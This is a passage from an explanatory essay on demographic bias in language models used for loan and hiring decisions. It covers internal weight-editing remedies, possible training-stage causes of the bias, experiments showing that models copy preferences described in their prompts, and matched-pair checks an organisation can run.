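Internal editing also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A bank can edit an open model that it runs itself, but not a commercial chatbot that it reaches over the internet. Karvonen and Marks could therefore test their remedy only on open models, though a chatbot's developer could apply it to its own models.

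Their edit covered two races and two genders, and they didn't test it on age or nationality. Age is a continuous scale, and moving everyone to the midpoint, middle age, would hide the user's actual age, which matters for retirement saving. Nationality has many more than two values. The averages for ten nationalities can differ in up to nine independent directions, so an edit that equalises Canadians and Nigerians might leave a gap between Canadians and Pakistanis. It might also interfere with questions about visas, which the model can't answer properly without knowing the user's nationality.

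### Why training might produce the preference

These experiments locate the effect in a trained model, but they don't explain why the model favours one group, because several kinds of training could produce the same direction.

The simplest explanation, that models learn the preference from text written by people, seems incomplete. Text probably does teach a model which names go with which groups, and it contains stereotypes such as the tendency to portray women as younger than men. But if models only copied society's prejudices, their preferences should resemble those of the American employers who favoured White names. Gao and colleagues found that pattern only in the oldest of the OpenAI models they tested. A 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61, and the 2026 models showed no gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured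 men by 1.92 points, and models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither.

The reversal probably came from a change in how developers build models, because the prejudices in human writing as a whole did not reverse in a year. The newer models also differ in size and in the selection of text they learned from, and the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The raters' preferences could shape the model, which is one of two explanations Tamkin and colleagues offered for Claude 2.0's results, but there is little direct evidence. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. It found that prompting them to represent a particular group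 did not reliably bring them closer to that group's opinions, so a prompt is unlikely to correct a reward model that leans towards some people's views. However, a reward model that agrees with a group's opinions may not favour its members in a loan decision.

Tamkin and colleagues' other explanation was that training against prejudice had overgeneralised. A model that has learned not to disparage Black people or women might start to favour them. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are in that direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes the preference for women as a general property of how developers now train models to behave, because it also appeared with Japanese prompts, companies and résumés. That finding makes Western résumé conventions an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause is overgeneralisation or raters' preferences, since both would carry over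 into Japanese. The opposite regional preferences of large and small models don't show this either.

A developer could distinguish these explanations by saving a copy of one model after each stage of training and running the same matched pairs on every copy. A gap that exists before training on ratings must come from the training text. If the gap appears only after training on ratings, the developer could repeat that stage with different raters, or without the examples about prejudice, and see which change removes the gap.

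### Copying what people prefer

Models may also reproduce preferences described in their input. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. They added that people treated the currencies differently, for instance preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In other sessions, they swapped the names.

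The models then chose between a lottery and a sure payment. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, so it was always worth 10. The sure payment was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. A model that chose based only on value should treat a sure payment of 5 Tenits the same as one of 5 Tanas.

Both models took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people preferred. With 10 units on offer, they accepted the popular currency and turned down the other in 37.5 per cent of sessions. This imitation fell to 17 per cent of sessions with 5 units on offer, when accepting meant giving up half the value.

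A second experiment replaced the examples with choices that reveal nothing about the currencies, such as people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its written answers that people preferred them. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but the prompt still stated of the two currencies that people "tend to treat them differently", and the models may have relied on this more than on the examples.

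Both experiments put the preference in the prompt, so they show that models can copy a preference they have just read, but they are weaker evidence about what models absorb in training. Imitation also doesn't easily explain the recent hiring results, because a model that copied employers' behaviour would favour White names. A model might instead copy what people write about hiring, much of which condemns discrimination, but that would be hard to distinguish from the effects of training against prejudice.

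The currency results bear more directly on what organisations put in their prompts. A bank might include past loan decisions to show the model its standards. If its officers approved Canadians more readily than equally qualified Nigerians, the model could copy that preference along with the standards. The bank can check by running its matched pairs with and without those decisions in the prompt.
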